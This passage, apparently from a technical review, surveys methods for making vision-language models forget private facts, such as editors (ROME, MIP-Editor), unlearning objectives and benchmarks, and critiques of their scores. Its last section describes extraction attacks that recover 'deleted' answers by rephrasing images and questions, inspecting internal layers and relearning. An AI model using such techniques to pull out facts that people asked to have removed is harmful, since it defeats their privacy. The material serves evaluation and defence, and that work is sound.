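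The experiments combined three editors (ROME, in-context editing and WISE) with three targets. The targets were the word "dummy", a false answer and an avoidant answer written by GPT-4. Earlier work had found "dummy" more effective with ROME than "I don't know". A statistical test then checked whether TOFU's ratios between the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers were distributed differently in the edited and retrained models. A p-value above 0.05, which indicates no clear difference, counts as a pass.

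Of the nine combinations, only ROME with "dummy" (p = 0.12) and in-context editing with false answers (p = 0.25) passed. None of the four unlearning methods in the comparison did. Both passing combinations made the model perform worse on other material, which TOFU summarises in a utility score. The retrained model scored 0.61, in-context editing 0.47 and ROME 0.15.

ROME's pass means very little because the edit badly damaged the model. The edited model answered a question about an author's genre with "dummy dummy dummy", and its answers about the retained authors contained only 9% of the right words. With the other two targets, ROME produced gibberish. The test did not detect this damage because it measures only the ratio between probabilities, and a badly damaged model can have ratios similar to those of a model that never learned the facts.

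In-context editing with false answers also produced text closer to the retrained model's. Its answers to the forget questions contained 42% of the words in the correct answers, compared with 41% for the retrained model, which had no knowledge of these authors but still guessed in the expected style. This supports the earlier point that a retrained model may guess where an edited one refuses.

WISE failed with all three targets, partly because the software that Hossain and Kagal used did not apply WISE's edits when the model generated text. The model therefore kept giving almost the same answers as before the edits.

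### MIP-Editor: editing paths in a VLM

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, designed a method for VLMs, MIP-Editor. It tries to remove a fact both when the user shows a picture and when the user types a question. Earlier methods scored each neuron separately, but MIP-Editor looks for a path, a set of neurons in successive layers that together contribute to an answer. It works in four steps:

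1. Find a path for text in the MLP layers of the language model. Starting with the first layer, add the neuron that most increases the path's score.
2. Find a path for pictures in the same way, in the MLP layers of the vision part.
3. Set the neurons on both paths to zero.
4. Retrain only those neurons, so that the model's internal states for the forget set become meaningless while those for the retain set stay as they were.

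The score for a text path is

S = Σⱼ wⱼ · Σₖ Σₗ ∂F(k·w/m)/∂wₗ.

Here w lists the normal activations of the neurons on the path, and F is the probability of the expected answer. The method raises the activations from near zero to normal in m steps, numbered k, and at each step adds up how strongly F responds to every neuron on the path. For pictures, it uses the logarithm of the probability and squares each response. Squaring removes the sign, so a neuron that lowers the answer's probability can score as highly as one that raises it.

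For the fourth step, let h₀(x) be the original model's internal state for input x at a chosen layer, and h(x) the state during retraining. The method picks a random direction u and minimises

‖h(x_f) − λ‖h₀(x_f)‖u‖² + γ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²,

where x_f comes from the forget set and x_r from the retain set. The first term pushes forgotten inputs towards the random direction, with λ setting the strength, and the second, weighted by γ, preserves the rest. Despite its name, MIP-Editor therefore has no chosen answer. It is closer to RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles internal states, than to ROME or MEND.

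The main tests used MLLMU-Bench, which has profiles of 500 fictitious people and 153 celebrities. The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning, in percent, for different shares of the data to forget:

| Model and share to forget | Pictures: forget | Pictures: retain | Text: forget | Text: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 5% | 39.2 → 4.8 | 37.7 → 58.2 | 49.6 → 9.6 | 47.2 → 36.8 |
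| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 10% | 37.2 → 5.2 | 37.9 → 45.3 | 54.8 → 36.4 | 46.6 → 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 15% | 38.7 → 6.7 | 37.5 → 55.7 | 49.9 → 33.1 | 47.0 → 46.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 5% | 56.8 → 38.4 | 51.6 → 47.2 | 50.4 → 36.8 | 52.6 → 47.3 |

The paper's headline forgetting rate, 87.75%, is the first row's drop from 39.2% to 4.8% as a share of the original accuracy. The same calculation gives only 32% for LLaVA. In Qwen, forgetting through pictures remained strong with larger forget sets, but forgetting through text fell to about a third. If Torvander were in such a forget set, the model might stop naming Ystad when a user shows her photograph but still name it when the user types her name.

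An accuracy of 4.8% may also be too low. In these classification questions the model selects an answer, so a model that had never seen the profiles would sometimes be right by chance (25% of the time with four options). Li, Li and colleagues did not compare their results with a retrained model, so they cannot say what accuracy to aim for. Accuracy on the retain set rose from 37.7% to 58.2% instead of staying the same, probably because of the additional training on that set.

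Without the retraining in step 4, accuracy on the forget set's picture questions was 43.6%, slightly higher than in the original model, so setting neurons to zero did not remove the facts. Restricting the change to the paths mainly limits damage to the retain set. Scrambling internal states without this restriction lowered accuracy on the forget set's picture questions to 8.0%, but also reduced accuracy on the retain set to 14.7%.

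In the published examples, the model can also misdescribe the scene after unlearning. One picture in the forget set shows a woman called Hina Ameen holding a book in a rocky landscape. After unlearning, the model described "Maria Garcia" holding a map in a lush meadow. Li, Li and colleagues count this as successful forgetting, but by the standard Ma and colleagues set for FIUBench, the model should still have described the scene correctly.

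### Do editors break down when many facts must go?

Zeng, Gu and colleagues object that editors are generally designed to change a few isolated facts, and that using them on many facts at once causes catastrophic forgetting. Deletion requests can easily become this large, because one person's profile may contain dozens of facts, each of which a user can ask about in many ways. Zeng, Gu and colleagues did not test any knowledge editor themselves, but other results support their objection. ROME and MEMIT ruined Llama 2 when used to add as few as 40 refusals, and MEND broke down in LLaVA after about 20 successive ordinary edits.

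The objection applies less to some editors than to others. AlphaEdit and WISE, both designed for long sequences, handled 80 real-world facts without collapsing, and merging the questions kept ROME and MEMIT from collapsing. MEMIT can insert thousands of facts at once, and its failure may be partly due to its settings. To save computation, Li and colleagues used only 1,000 samples to estimate which keys it should preserve.

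Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) used 100,000 samples in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, and MEMIT did much less damage in their tests. They wanted text-only models to forget everything about a person, and they argue that ordinary editing methods fail because they calculate each edit separately. The edit that hides a birthplace may then conflict with the one that hides an occupation.

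The CAE method collects facts about the person from the database Wikidata, turns them into prompts and adds rewordings. It keeps the prompts whose keys best represent the whole set. For each of these prompts, it searches for a change to the model's internal state that makes the model answer "Unknown", with a penalty that keeps the changed states close to one another. It then writes all the changes into the weights with MEMIT's formula.

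The researchers applied this to 100 public figures in Llama 3. The table shows accuracy in percent on questions about the person and on questions about closely related facts that the model should keep:

| Method | About the person | Related facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 |

CAE removes the most facts, but it also does the most damage to related knowledge. AlphaEdit, the best editor in Li and colleagues' overall assessment, leaves most of the facts in place here. It only makes changes in directions that barely affect other knowledge, which may be too restrictive for removing everything the model has learned about a person.

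This answers the objection for many facts about one person, but only partly for many people. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues removed each of the 100 people from a fresh copy of the model. They tested removals in sequence with only five people, and forgetting remained stable. CAE also did worse on questions that avoided the person's name, which could be a problem for VLMs because a user can show a photograph of Torvander without naming her. CAE would suit someone who wanted every fact about them removed from the model, but Torvander wants to remove the fact about her home town and keep the one about her violin.

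LiveEdit, M-ORE and ScopeEdit all kept reliability above 90% after 100 edits in LLaVA, but those edits inserted new answers, not refusals. It is still largely an open question whether 100 refusals would also stay within their scope in a VLM, especially since refusals spread so easily in fine-tuned VLMs.

### What a low forget score leaves open

Nearly all of these scores measure the answers a model gives, or the probabilities it assigns to them. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) therefore classifies the effect of editing as suppression of behaviour. The scores do not test whether someone could recover the answer by other means.

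Some of Li and colleagues' own measurements suggest that traces remain. After AlphaEdit had removed 20 contract facts from Mistral, the model's answers contained only 5% of the right words. Yet 47% of the correct tokens were still among the 100 that the model ranked most likely at that point, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Common words would often rank that high anyway, but an unlearning method that trained the model to refuse brought the figure down to 4%. Two models can therefore both appear to have forgotten a fact while differing greatly in how highly they rank the right answer.

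In-context editing and WISE certainly leave the fact in the model, and anyone with access to the model can bypass the edit to retrieve it. UnLOK-VQA, a benchmark covered in the section on recovering deleted facts, tests refusal targets in VLMs against attackers who try to extract the remaining information.

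## Deleting a fact with unlearning methods for vision-language models

Unlearning methods train the model to do worse on a forget set, such as photographs of Torvander paired with questions about where she grew up. Researchers developed most of these methods for text-only models and adapted them to VLMs by adding pictures to the training examples. In a VLM, unlike in a text-only model, the developer can target either what the model knows about Torvander or its ability to recognise her face.

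### What the training minimises

Let L(F) be the model's average loss on the forget set and L(R) its average loss on the retain set. The loss is large when the model assigns low probability to the correct answers. Most experiments use one of four objectives or a mixture of them.

Gradient ascent minimises −L(F), so every step makes the correct answers less probable. This quantity has no lower bound. Cutting a probability from 5% to 0.5% lowers it as much as cutting one from 50% to 5%, so training keeps changing the model for as long as it runs.

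Gradient difference minimises −L(F) + λL(R). The second term adds ordinary training on the retain set R to repair the damage as it occurs, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p is the probability that the model now gives to the correct answer and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it. Each example pushes the weights in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but with a strength multiplied by 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β). This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes improbable, so the method slows itself down. With β = 0.1, the factor is still 0.67 when the probability has fallen to a thousandth of its original value.

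Representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles internal states, with nearly the same loss as MIP-Editor's last step:

‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²,

where h and h₀ are again the states of the current and original models and u is a random direction. RMU gives its target a fixed length c, whereas MIP-Editor scales the target to each input's original state.

Two further methods, refusal training and direct preference optimisation (DPO), supply a replacement answer. DPO teaches the model to prefer a refusal or a false answer to the true one. None of these formulas includes the retrained reference model, so any of the methods can remove less or more than retraining would.

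### Inventing people in order to forget them

Three benchmarks fine-tune a VLM on facts about invented people and then make it forget some of those people. The retrained reference is a second copy of the model, fine-tuned without the people to be forgotten, and it takes no more compute to train than the first.

For FIUBench, the benchmark of 400 synthetic faces, Ma and colleagues wrote 20 questions about each face. They first checked that LLaVA couldn't already answer them, and found only 3.4% of the private keywords in its replies. The table gives their results for unlearning 5% of the faces in a small LLaVA model. "Usefulness" averages several measures of what the model should still be able to do. "Keywords" is the share of private keywords that still appear in its answers. The membership score comes from an attack that uses the least probable tokens of an answer, and a high score suggests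 that the model was trained on that answer.

| Method | Usefulness | Keywords | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 88.6 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Gradient difference | 61.6 | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| Gradient ascent with predictions held steady on the retain set | 78.2 | 41.2 | 42.1 |
| Refusal training | 64.5 | 6.9 | 64.2 |

Gradient ascent matches the reference on both measures of forgetting but halves the model's usefulness. After refusal training, the model gives fewer correct keywords than a model never trained on these people, which still gets some right by guessing. Yet its membership score is the highest of all. Ma and colleagues conclude that the private knowledge is still there. They are probably right, but their attack, as they define it, scores the answer the model generates, so a model that assigns very high probability to its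 refusals could get a high score for that reason alone.

The size of the forget set matters too. With 1% of the faces to forget, the methods had trouble removing anything. With 10%, those based on gradient ascent made the model forget completely, but usefulness fell to around 20. Ma and colleagues also tried gradient difference with the original questions replaced by descriptions that a language model had written from each profile. Usefulness was 73.5, but the membership score was 50.1. Torvander's developer would have to work with substitute material like this.

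Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) built *CLEAR* by adding pictures to TOFU, a text-only benchmark about 200 invented authors. They generated 2,000 faces and matched one to each author by age, gender and ethnicity. They then used an image generator to place the authors in scenes suggested by their biographies. CLEAR contains 3,770 captioned pictures and 4,000 text questions with answers. Extra tests on 150 celebrity faces and on ordinary questions about pictures measure the side effects of unlearning.

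The paper's main scores run from 0 to 1. Each is the harmonic mean of word overlap, the probability of the right answer and TOFU's ratio between incorrect and correct answers, so it is zero whenever one of the three is zero. With 20 authors to forget, a LLaVA model scored 0.35 on the forget set before unlearning, and the retrained reference model scored 0.19. Both scored 0.51 on the retain set. DPO came closest to the reference, with 0.22 on the forget set and 0.48 on the retain set, followed by a mixture of gradient ascent and refusal training, with 0.25 and 0.51. Gradient ascent and RMU scored 0.00 on both sets. The paper's results for gradient difference are inconsistent, with 0.00 on both sets in one table and 0.37 and 0.51 in another.

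CLEAR also compares each model directly with the retrained reference, using the distribution of TOFU's ratio across questions. A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical. The model scores 0.85 before unlearning and 0.84 after DPO. None of the eleven methods raises the score, so by this measure none brings the model closer to the retrained reference.

The third benchmark is MLLMU-Bench, which was also used to test MIP-Editor. Half of its questions about each invented person come with a portrait and half with only a name, so it can show whether a model has forgotten a person by sight, by name or both. The methods in the next two parts depend on this distinction.

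### Which weights to train

The objectives don't specify which weights to change. The simplest choice is to train all of them, or to train LoRA adapters throughout the language model. Other methods train only the parts that process the image, or only weights and neurons that seem tied to the forget set, as MIP-Editor does. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and intervene when the model runs, for example with instructions in the prompt. *MMUNLEARNER* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites such methods for text-only models and notes that they often don't make the model forget enough.

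Ma and colleagues used gradient difference to train different parts of the small LLaVA model and compared the results. Training the language model alone gave the highest usefulness, 64.8, but left a membership score of 18.8. Training only the projector gave a usefulness of 61.0 and a membership score of 12.6, almost the same as training both. Training the image encoder with the projector gave the lowest usefulness, 58.1, and left a membership score of 16.5.

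Changing only the projector, the smallest part of the model, is enough to reach the reference's membership score. Every question in FIUBench comes with a picture, and every picture passes through the projector. The result is therefore what one would expect if the language model still held the facts but could no longer connect them to the faces.

### MMUnlearner: forgetting the face, keeping the facts

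Huo and colleagues aim to cut that connection. They want a VLM to behave as if its training on images had never included pictures of the target. It should fail to recognise the person but still see everything else in the picture and answer typed questions about the person. This makes sense for someone who fears that strangers will identify her from a snapshot. It would not help Torvander with Ystad, because a user who types her name would still get the answer.

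Their method, MMUnlearner, is gradient difference with a mask that protects certain weights from the forget term:

loss = −m ⊙ L(F) + L(R).

The mask m has one entry for each weight, either 0 or 1, and ⊙ applies it weight by weight. To compute it, Huo and colleagues take two sets of examples. The target set T contains picture questions about the people to forget. The preserved set P contains typed questions about those same people, and both kinds of question about everyone else. For each weight, they compute the gradient of the loss on each set and square it, which estimates how much the answers depend on that weight. Then

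m = 1 if (gradient on T)² / (gradient on P)² ≥ 1, and m = 0 otherwise.

Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.3 on pictures of Torvander and 0.1 on the preserved set. The ratio of the squared gradients is 9, so the forget term can change this weight. A second weight has gradients of 0.2 and 0.4, which give a ratio of 0.25, so the mask protects it even though it helps the model recognise her. The method computes the mask once, from the original model.

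The table gives accuracy in percent for LLaVA-1.5 on MLLMU-Bench. All the methods trained on picture questions only.

| Method | Targets, by picture | Targets, by name | Others, by picture | Others, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45.8 | 38.4 | 45.2 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 43.2 | 32.5 | 45.0 | 32.2 |
| Gradient difference | 40.0 | 33.6 | 44.3 | 31.5 |
| NPO | 43.2 | 33.6 | 45.2 | 32.2 |
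| MMUnlearner | 31.2 | 34.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 |

Gradient ascent, applied only to pictures of the targets, lowered accuracy on those pictures by 2.6 points and on typed questions about the targets by 5.9. Accuracy on typed questions about other people fell by almost as much. MMUnlearner lowered accuracy on pictures of the targets much more, but it also lowered accuracy on typed questions about them by 4.2 points. The effect was more limited to pictures in Qwen2-VL, where accuracy fell from 55.2% to 44.0% on pictures of the targets but only from 55.0% to 54.4% on typed questions.

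One published example concerns an invented architect, Anika Graves. After unlearning with MMUnlearner, the model misidentified her as a marine biologist when shown her portrait, but still gave her correct birth year, 1985, when asked about her by name. Models treated with the other methods still identified her as an architect from the portrait but wrongly gave her birth year as 1992. In this example, MMUnlearner therefore removed the visual knowledge and kept the textual knowledge, as intended, but it also replaced the correct occupation with a false one.

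Huo and colleagues report no scores for a retrained reference, so it isn't clear what accuracy the model should have reached. When they trained only the image encoder, accuracy on pictures of the targets fell to 33.6%, but accuracy on pictures of real celebrities also fell, from 47.4% to 38.3%. When they trained the language model and projector instead, accuracy on the celebrity pictures was 46.5%.

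### Visual knowledge distillation

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, share this goal but freeze the language model. They reason that if the facts are in the language model and recognition happens earlier, changing the image encoder and the projector should be enough. They face the same difficulty as Huo and colleagues, which is that careless training of the visual part harms the model's general visual ability.

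Their explanation is that the usual training signal starts at the answer and must pass back through the whole frozen language model before it reaches the weights that can change. They therefore add a signal at the projector itself. The original model acts as a teacher. For pictures in the retain set, the projector's output f should stay close to the teacher's output t:

loss = −m ⊙ αL(F, pictures) + L(F, text) + L(R, pictures) + L(R, text) + β‖f − t‖².

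The method sets α to 1.25 and β to 0.3. The mask m works as in MMUnlearner. Before this training, the method removes neurons, mainly in the deeper layers of the image encoder, that are much more active on pictures of the targets than on everything else.

The distillation term makes the approach workable because it preserves most of the model's accuracy on pictures of people other than the targets. When Wang and colleagues trained the visual part of LLaVA with neither the mask nor the term, accuracy fell to 15.8% on pictures of the targets and from 45.2% to 20.5% on pictures of other people. With the term alone, the two figures were 30.8% and 40.7%. Adding the mask to the term gave 29.8% and 45.0%. Freezing the language model cut the training time by more than half.

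MMUnlearner scored 31.2% on the targets, so the new method is ahead by 1.4 points. Most published scores for this test are multiples of 0.8, which suggests it has about 125 questions, so the lead would be about two questions. The new method keeps 45.0% on pictures of other people, against 44.2% for MMUnlearner, which is a similarly small gain.

The drop in accuracy on typed questions about the targets, from 38.4% to 35.8%, is also odd. A question without a picture never passes through the parts that Wang and colleagues trained, so the answers should not have changed. Perhaps the test supplied a blank image with each question.

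Wang and colleagues then tried to restore the forgotten material by training the model briefly on a fifth of the forget set. Over five rounds, accuracy on pictures of the targets rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. The same training raised accuracy from 29.1% to 37.4% for MMUnlearner and from 38.6% to 42.9% for MANU, a method that removes neurons.

This may be durable forgetting, or the pruned visual part may have become bad at learning these faces at all. A model that learned that fifth by heart would reach about 43% if the test included those examples, but this one rose by only 1.3 points. Giving a retrained reference the same five rounds would help to decide between the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one. The test also covers only recognition. The facts about the targets are still in the language model, because the method is designed to keep them there.

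### Can the scores be trusted?

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, argue that many scores of this kind are uninterpretable, and propose three checks to run first:

1. The model must have learned the forget set. Its accuracy there must exceed the retrained reference's by at least 15 percentage points, while their accuracy on the retain set may differ by at most 3. No forget question may have a duplicate in the retain set.
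2. The scoring rule must separate right answers from wrong ones.
3. The training code must carry out the intended procedure.

MMBench, a collection of general questions about pictures, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats questions with the answer options reordered. If a researcher splits the rows at random into a forget set and a retain set, about half of the questions in the forget set also have a copy in the retain set, so the model keeps training on answers it is supposed to forget.

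The second fault was a lenient scoring rule that accepts an answer if the correct option's letter appears anywhere in it. When the prompt did not list the options, an untrained model scored 87% when the rule looked for the right letter and 84% when it looked for a wrong one. The third check was to plant errors in the training code. Two of them, training for a single round and computing the loss on the question as well as the answer, removed nearly all memorisation of the forget set, yet both runs finished without an error message.

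MLLMU-Bench failed the first check. The trained model answered 18.9% of the forget questions correctly and the retrained reference 6.2%, and this gap of 12.7 points was below the threshold. The threshold is a judgment call, and the benchmark would have passed at 12 points. Khan and colleagues give a better reason for leaving the benchmark out. An unlearning method can lower accuracy by only 12.7 points before it matches the retrained reference, and with 100 questions the sampling error of a difference is 4 to 5 points.

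The training recipe is part of the problem, since the invented profiles can be learned. With longer and stronger training on fewer profiles, a LLaVA model named the right person 62% of the time, compared with 0% for its reference. The criticism still applies to the results for MMUnlearner and visual distillation. Their LLaVA model scored 45.8% on multiple-choice questions before unlearning, and without a retrained reference, there is no way to tell how much of that score came from guessing.

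After these checks, Khan and colleagues ran six methods at three learning rates on three VLMs from the LLaVA family, which gave 234 unlearned models. They measured how far each one ended from the retrained reference by

D = |difference in forget accuracy| + |difference in retain accuracy|.

For LLaVA on MMBench, the reference model correctly answers 81% of the forget questions and 96% of the retain questions. Its forget score is high because it can work out most of those answers without having seen the questions. The model before unlearning scores 99% and 95%, so its D is 0.19. A model that drops to 10% and 40% answers far fewer forget questions correctly, but it is further from the reference, with a D of 1.27.

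Such overshooting was common, with retain accuracy falling below 70% in 64 of the 234 models. Among these 64, models with lower forget accuracy tended to be farther from the reference, while among the other 170 they were usually closer to it. The ranking of methods also depended on the learning rate. In LLaVA, training on deliberately wrong options always gave the lowest forget accuracy, but at the highest learning rate it also left the model farthest from the reference. GEMMU, another critique from 2026, likewise found that the best method changes with the learning rate, as Khan and colleagues report.

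Of the 170 models that kept their retain accuracy, 132 ended up closer in D to the reference model, which never saw the data, than they were before unlearning. But 159 of the 170 moved farther from the reference in their internal states. This is good evidence against treating models with similar scores as equivalent, though Khan and colleagues trained only one reference per setting, so they could not measure how much two retrained models would differ.

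In a variant of the experiment, Khan and colleagues looked for knowledge that the scores had missed. They trained LLaVA with the answer options in several orders, so that it had to learn the content and not just a letter. They then took forget questions that the unlearned models answered wrongly and rearranged the options. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the models answered 25% of these correctly in every other order, compared with 6% for the reference. On MMBench, the figures were nearly the same, at 9% and 7%. All of these questions test general or school knowledge, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to private facts.

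### Does forgetting carry over between pictures and text?

A request to forget a fact usually comes in only one form. Torvander might send photographs, or only her name and the fact she wants removed. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces UNLINK-VL, a benchmark that tests whether a model that forgets a fact in one form also forgets it in the other.

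The facts come from Wikidata and cover 250 real people, landmarks, films and other things that two families of VLM recognised both by name and by picture. Each fact has two versions. For example, one training passage states that Taylor Swift was born in West Reading, Pennsylvania, and the other states the same of "the person in the picture". The test questions also come in both forms, and those with a picture use a different photograph from the one in training. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of Qwen3-VL-8B on the facts to forget when all its weights are trained.

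| Method | Trained on text: typed questions | Trained on text: picture questions | Trained on pictures: picture questions | Trained on pictures: typed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 | 74.2 | 52.4 | 66.8 |
| DPO | 58.9 | 75.8 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| NPO | 49.8 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 62.9 |
| Refusal training | 52.9 | 72.6 | 48.8 | 64.3 |

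Forgetting transfers only partly between text and pictures, and less from text to pictures than from pictures to text. When trained on text, NPO removed 41% of the model's original accuracy on typed questions but only 14% on picture questions. When trained on pictures, it removed 45% on picture questions and 26% on typed ones. The same asymmetry appeared with LoRA adapters and in a model four times the size.

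Even that 14% overstates the transfer. UNLINK-VL also tests whether the model keeps facts about 500 other things. After NPO training on text, accuracy on picture questions fell by 11.6 points for the targets and 11.9 for the other 500. The other three methods show much the same pattern, and gradient ascent lowered accuracy twice as much for the other 500 as for the targets. Text training seems to have made the models somewhat worse at picture questions in general, with little or no forgetting specific to the targets. Training on pictures had a partly selective effect on typed questions. With NPO, accuracy on them fell by 22.2 points for the targets and 12.5 for the other 500.

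UNLINK-VL uses real entities, so there is no reference model retrained without them, and these numbers don't show what accuracy a model should have after unlearning. Still, much of the knowledge remained. Even when training and test had the same form, the best method left the models answering nearly half of the questions correctly, and more than half when Liu and colleagues reworded them.

Results from CLEAR also show that unlearning with text is less effective than unlearning with pictures. Dontsov and colleagues trained LLaVA on both picture captions and typed facts, then unlearned with only one of the two. On the forget set, DPO on pictures lowered the model's score from 0.35 to 0.23, while DPO on text raised it to 0.42.

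How the model learned the fact may also matter. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares models that had learned to name people from pictures with models that had learned from written descriptions. It reports that in models that had learned from pictures, unlearning with descriptions mainly affected answers to descriptions and only slightly lowered accuracy on pictures. Researchers cannot separate the two cases for celebrities, because a VLM's training data contains many pictures and descriptions of them.

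Balaji and colleagues' study of harmful requests suggests the opposite, since training on text protected their models against pictures better than training on pictures protected them against text. Part of this contrast rests on little data. The typed test had only 72 questions, so its worst result, 13.9% unsafe answers, represents just ten answers.

Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between their three models to how each one connects vision to language. Forgetting carried over best from pictures to text in InstructBLIP, which compresses every image into 32 tokens before passing it to the language model. They may be right, but they tested only one model of each design, so other differences between the models could be responsible.

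A simpler explanation for the disagreement with UNLINK-VL is that the test images in the text-to-picture experiment are pictures of written words. Once the model has read "how to build a bomb" in an image, its language model receives nearly the same request that it learned to refuse in typed form. A photograph of a face, such as Torvander's, contains no such words, so the model has to supply the name itself. A developer who trains only on typed questions about her home town should therefore expect the model to keep answering when a user shows it her picture.

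## Testing whether a deleted fact can still be recovered

Most of the tests so far use the kind of question an ordinary user would ask about a deleted fact. An extraction test uses stronger methods to recover the fact. Someone looking for Torvander's home town could try other photographs of her or add a hint to the question. If the developer has published the weights, that person could also inspect the model's internal states or train it further. Any information about the target that can still be recovered is called residual knowledge.

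| Test | What the tester does | What recovery may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased inputs | Asks the same thing with another picture, another wording or both | The deletion covers little more than its own examples |
| Related context | Adds unspecific information about the subject | A weak link to the fact remains, or the hint made it easy to guess |
| Internal states | Looks for the answer in the model's intermediate layers | The model still works out the answer but doesn't give it |
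| Relearning | Trains the model briefly and sees how fast the answer returns | The weights still hold the fact, or the model learned it again |

Rephrasing and added context require only access to the model's answers. Inspecting internal states and relearning require access to the weights, and reversing an edit requires nothing else. The last column gives two explanations for some tests because a model that never knew the fact can also guess it from a hint or learn it from new examples. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for a model that never knew the fact.

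Researchers usually inspect internal states with the logit lens. A language model computes next-token probabilities from its final internal state h as softmax(Uh), where U is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary and softmax turns the scores Uh into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same calculation to the state at an earlier layer. If "Ystad" ranks high at layer 20 and low in the output, the later layers have suppressed an answer that earlier layers had produced.

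### Recovering answers from LLaVA

Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, built the benchmark UnLOK-VQA to run such tests on VLMs. It has 500 items, each with a picture, a question that requires outside knowledge, and a one-token answer. They kept only questions that LLaVA-1.5 already answered correctly. The model had learned these answers in its original training, which makes the test more realistic than one that uses facts about invented people, but it also means there is no model retrained without those facts to compare against.

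Each item comes with three other pictures for which the answer stays the same. One adds noise to the original, one replaces an irrelevant object, and an image generator creates the third from a description. Each item also has three other wordings of the question, the hardest of which adds text that encourages the model to answer. Further pictures and questions, with different answers, measure side effects. Software produced all this material, and about a quarter of the rephrased inputs and a third of the side-effect tests were faulty. After people removed the faulty ones, more than 90% of a sample passed a second check.

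To delete an answer, the researchers trained a rank-one LoRA update to one MLP matrix in layer 7 of the language model. They compared six training goals. An answer counted as recovered if it was among 20 candidates that a test produced. The table shows the percentage of answers recovered from the 7-billion-parameter model. The "top tokens" test takes its candidates from the most probable tokens at each layer, and the "changing tokens" test takes them from the tokens whose probability changes most from one layer to the next.

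| Goal of the deletion | Top tokens | Changing tokens | Top tokens, after training on unrelated data | Picture and question rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 77.7 | 93.0 | 81.7 | 78.9 |
| False answer | 42.3 | 47.7 | 46.8 | 48.5 |
| Lower probability of the answer | 30.0 | 29.6 | 41.2 | 45.5 |
| The same, trained on reworded questions too | 15.9 | 19.5 | 22.9 | 32.2 |
| Maximum uncertainty at each layer | 18.5 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 43.1 |
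| Answer removed from internal states | 3.6 | 13.3 | 12.1 | 15.7 |

Editing a model to refuse left up to 93% of the answers recoverable. Patil and colleagues measure the direct effect of an edit as (p − p*)/p, where p is the probability of the answer before the edit and p* the probability afterwards. An ordinary check like this would have missed the difference between refusal edits, which scored 0.965, and edits that simply lower the answer's probability, which scored 0.956. An answer that started at 80% would end at about 3% in either case. The most likely reason answers remain recoverable after a refusal edit is that the refusal only has to outrank the old answer, which can remain a close second throughout the network. The recovery rate is strong evidence against treating a refusal edit as deletion in a VLM.

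Rephrasing recovers many answers even when the deletion directly lowers their probability. Against this kind of deletion, a new picture recovered 32.0%, a new wording 39.0%, and the two together 45.5%. Patil and colleagues conclude that combining picture and text makes extraction more effective, but their paper elsewhere reports 46.3% for the same kind of new wording alone, which weakens the evidence for this. For refusals, the paper gives two different figures for the hardest wording, 79.3% and 34.3%, so the results from internal states are safer evidence that refusals fail.

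The most effective training goal was to push the answer out of the top tokens at several layers as well as in the output. This lowered recovery to 3.6% when the test searched the top tokens and to 15.7% when it rephrased the inputs, while accuracy on random other questions dropped by about 3 points. The 3.6% understates how much can be recovered, because that test inspects the same rankings that the training changed. In the same edited models, a test that looks at changes between layers recovers 13.3% of the answers.

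The column for unrelated data shows recovery after extra training that did not teach the deleted answers. Where deletion had lowered the answers' probability, this training raised recovery from 30.0% to 41.2%, so some answers must still have been present, although the earlier test did not recover them.

Patil and colleagues also tried changing the projector instead of the language model to remove the answers from the model's internal states. Rephrasing then recovered 57.3% of the answers, compared with 15.7% when they changed the language model. As with Ma and colleagues' projector-only training, the language model probably still contained the facts, and in this case they could be recovered using a different picture.

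Fewer deleted answers could be recovered from the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA than from the smaller one. Patil and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust, but they compared only two sizes, with one deletion goal and two tests.

### What 20 guesses mean

Patil and colleagues allow 20 candidates because a determined person may be able to try several guesses or check which is right. A stalker with a list of 20 towns could look for Torvander in each. Allowing 20 candidates makes the percentages higher than a reader might expect. If the candidates are independent replies, a deleted answer that appears in 1% of replies will be recovered in 18% of tests, and one that appears in 5% will be recovered in 64%. A recovery rate of 45.5% corresponds to the answer appearing in about 3% of replies, if that share is the same for every item.

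The paper gives no chance baseline and no recovery rate for the unedited model. Twenty tokens drawn at random from LLaVA's vocabulary of 32,000 would almost never include the answer, but sensible guesses would include it much more often. In one published item, the question is what kind of habitat a picture shows, and the answer is "forest". In another, the question is what problem someone would have taking a suitcase on a plane, and the answer is "cat", because a cat is lying in it. A model with no stored answer to either question could still recognize the trees and the cat, so "recovery" in such cases may only reflect the model's ability to interpret images, which a good deletion should leave intact.

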